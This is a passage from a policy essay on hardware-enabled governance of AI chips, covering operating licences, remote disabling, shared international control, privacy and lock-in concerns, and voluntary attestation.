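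Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to build this into the leading AI chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in leading AI development, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. Replacing a part that servers already have would be quicker. They favour the network card, because a cluster's data has to pass through it and another manufacturer might be able to supply it. New firmware would be faster still, but an attacker can make some chips accept unauthorised firmware by disturbing the voltage at the right instant.

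They suggest that developers might tolerate an extra cost of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong political support. The company's chips are worth about $150 million, so the extra cost would be $1.5–3 million, $7.5 million or $30 million.

Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres planned for the rest of the decade. That no longer looks achievable, at least for the full design. In April 2026, Ansari found that nobody had fabricated it or tested it against physical attacks. Petrie and colleagues are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible". That is plausible, but early versions might offer little more than the TEEs already on sale.

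### Licences and remote disabling

An *operating licence* is a signed permission that expires. A chip that requires one stops or slows down unless the issuer renews the licence. The issuer doesn't have to send a command to disable the chip, so disconnecting it from the network won't keep it running at full speed after the licence expires.

Ansari describes two designs. In one, thousands of tiny circuits spread across the chip each control some essential function and check the licence independently. Ten thousand of them, with up to 40,000 transistors each, would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Ansari doubts that so few transistors leave room for defences against power measurement and voltage attacks. The other design, which RAND proposed, reduces an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance.

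The length of the licence determines how much a violator can do before the chip stops. A three-month licence would outlast the company's sixty-day run, so withholding renewal couldn't stop it. With a weekly licence, the company could continue for at most seven days after the issuer decided not to renew, using up to 672,000 more chip-hours. But with a weekly licence, an eight-day failure at the issuer would stop every honest customer's chips. The issuer would become a target for hackers and for governments in a dispute.

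### Who controls the switch

The most serious political objection is that whoever issues the licences could shut down another country's AI. Ansari rates remote disabling as speculative for this reason, separately from any engineering problems. The few states that produce the chips, above all the United States, would hold this power. Gomes cites estimates that the US has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%, and that only 30 countries host public cloud regions with GPUs. A Malaysian hospital that relied on licensed chips would have no say in whether they were shut off. The International Atomic Energy Agency can't turn off a member's reactors, which weakens the comparison supporters often make between these schemes and nuclear inspection.

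Petrie and colleagues' answer is shared control, in which certain actions, such as large training runs, could need approval from several governments. Whether this reassures anyone depends on what happens when those governments disagree. If every renewal needs unanimous approval, any one government can stop every chip by refusing, while requiring unanimity to stop a chip lets any one government protect a violator. A majority vote removes both vetoes, but a state that expects to be outvoted has little reason to join.

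No voting rule eliminates this trade-off, but a narrower switch would reduce it. Petrie and colleagues list permanently allowing some workloads as a possible baseline rule. The hospital's chips could then keep running no matter what the governments decided, and only very large training runs would need fresh approval. Ansari points out that nobody has yet implemented a detailed design for shared control.

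States could also make narrower promises and keep the switch themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses "sovereignty guarantees", in which a state shows that its AI development won't threaten the security of others. It might promise not to develop technology that would undermine their nuclear deterrents. Leading states would much prefer this to a limit on their overall progress. But a promise can cover only the technologies people foresee, and better hardware can't change that. By the time an unforeseen technology appeared, lagging states might be too far behind to respond.

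To address the fear of hidden control, Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor to be fully open source, so that every government can look for backdoors. But publishing the design doesn't show that the factory followed it. Inspectors would have to watch production and take apart a random sample. If 1% of the company's 4,000 devices had a backdoor, dismantling 300 would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If dismantling them also destroyed the AI chips, it would cost about $11 million. The AI chip itself would still be a proprietary product that only a few companies can make. Sardar and colleagues quote a spokesperson for Germany's information security agency, who said that confidential computing alone can't satisfy the requirements of digital sovereignty.

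### Surveillance, lock-in and small users

A system that records who trains what, and when, would be useful to a competitor or an oppressive government. Ritz and colleagues warn that if a machine signs evidence for several sessions with the same key, anyone who sees the evidence can link those sessions. A permanent processor identifier, which Sakurai's scheme needs to prevent mixing, makes linking even easier, so better binding tends to reduce anonymity. Ritz and colleagues recommend encrypting the evidence so that only the verifier can read it, and telling the relying party only what it needs to know. These measures limit what most outsiders can learn, but the verifier still sees a lot.

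Chip makers could also use the same circuits for commercial purposes. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock, and RAND compared its own licensing design to them. A maker could refuse to license second-hand chips, or refuse to attest servers that contain a rival's network card. The Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's technical development, has warned that requiring attestation for otherwise open services could undermine the internet's openness. According to Ritz and colleagues, the board accepts attestation where a service restricts access on purpose. Renting 4,000 export-controlled chips is clearly such a case, unlike opening a web page. A law that required attestation could also forbid makers from attaching commercial conditions to it. Such a ban would be easier to enforce if someone other than the maker issued the licences.

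Small users risk exclusion because compliance has fixed costs, which an established AI company can afford more easily than a university. Ansari lists capture by large firms and the suppression of academic research among the dangers. Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative drive people to use AI out of sight, and cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey is about office workers and chatbots, so it is weak evidence about compute, but chip smuggling suggests that determined buyers also evade restrictions.

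The best answer is to leave small jobs alone. Petrie and colleagues suggest a cap on cluster size as a minimal rule for small-scale users. Under that rule, a student with eight chips would never need a licence, and nobody would have to check what the chips were doing. This gives up control over small models, including dangerous ones, but attestation was never likely to offer much control over them because they can run on ordinary computers.

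### Voluntary disclosure

Attestation can spread without governments making it compulsory. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) sets out the commercial reasons for offering it. A business customer could check that it is getting the model it pays for, not a cheaper substitute. A foreign customer could send data to an American cloud company without relying on the company's word about confidentiality. An importer of American chips could show export officials that it is using them as promised. In each case, the party being checked benefits from disclosing and can choose what to reveal and to whom.

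The Malaysian data centre might attest its servers simply to win the licensor's business. No government would control an off switch, and a customer who disliked the terms could go elsewhere. That freedom also limits what disclosure can achieve. Ansari finds that self-regulation suits only a few of the twenty mechanisms, because firms won't voluntarily adopt hardware that restricts them or share records with competitors.

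A company that is breaking the rules won't volunteer the evidence either, but the lack of evidence may become a useful sign. If nearly every large data centre in Malaysia attested its servers, inspectors would have a good reason to start with the ones that didn't. For now, a missing attestation is only weak evidence of wrongdoing, because too many honest operators have older chips or have never set up attestation.
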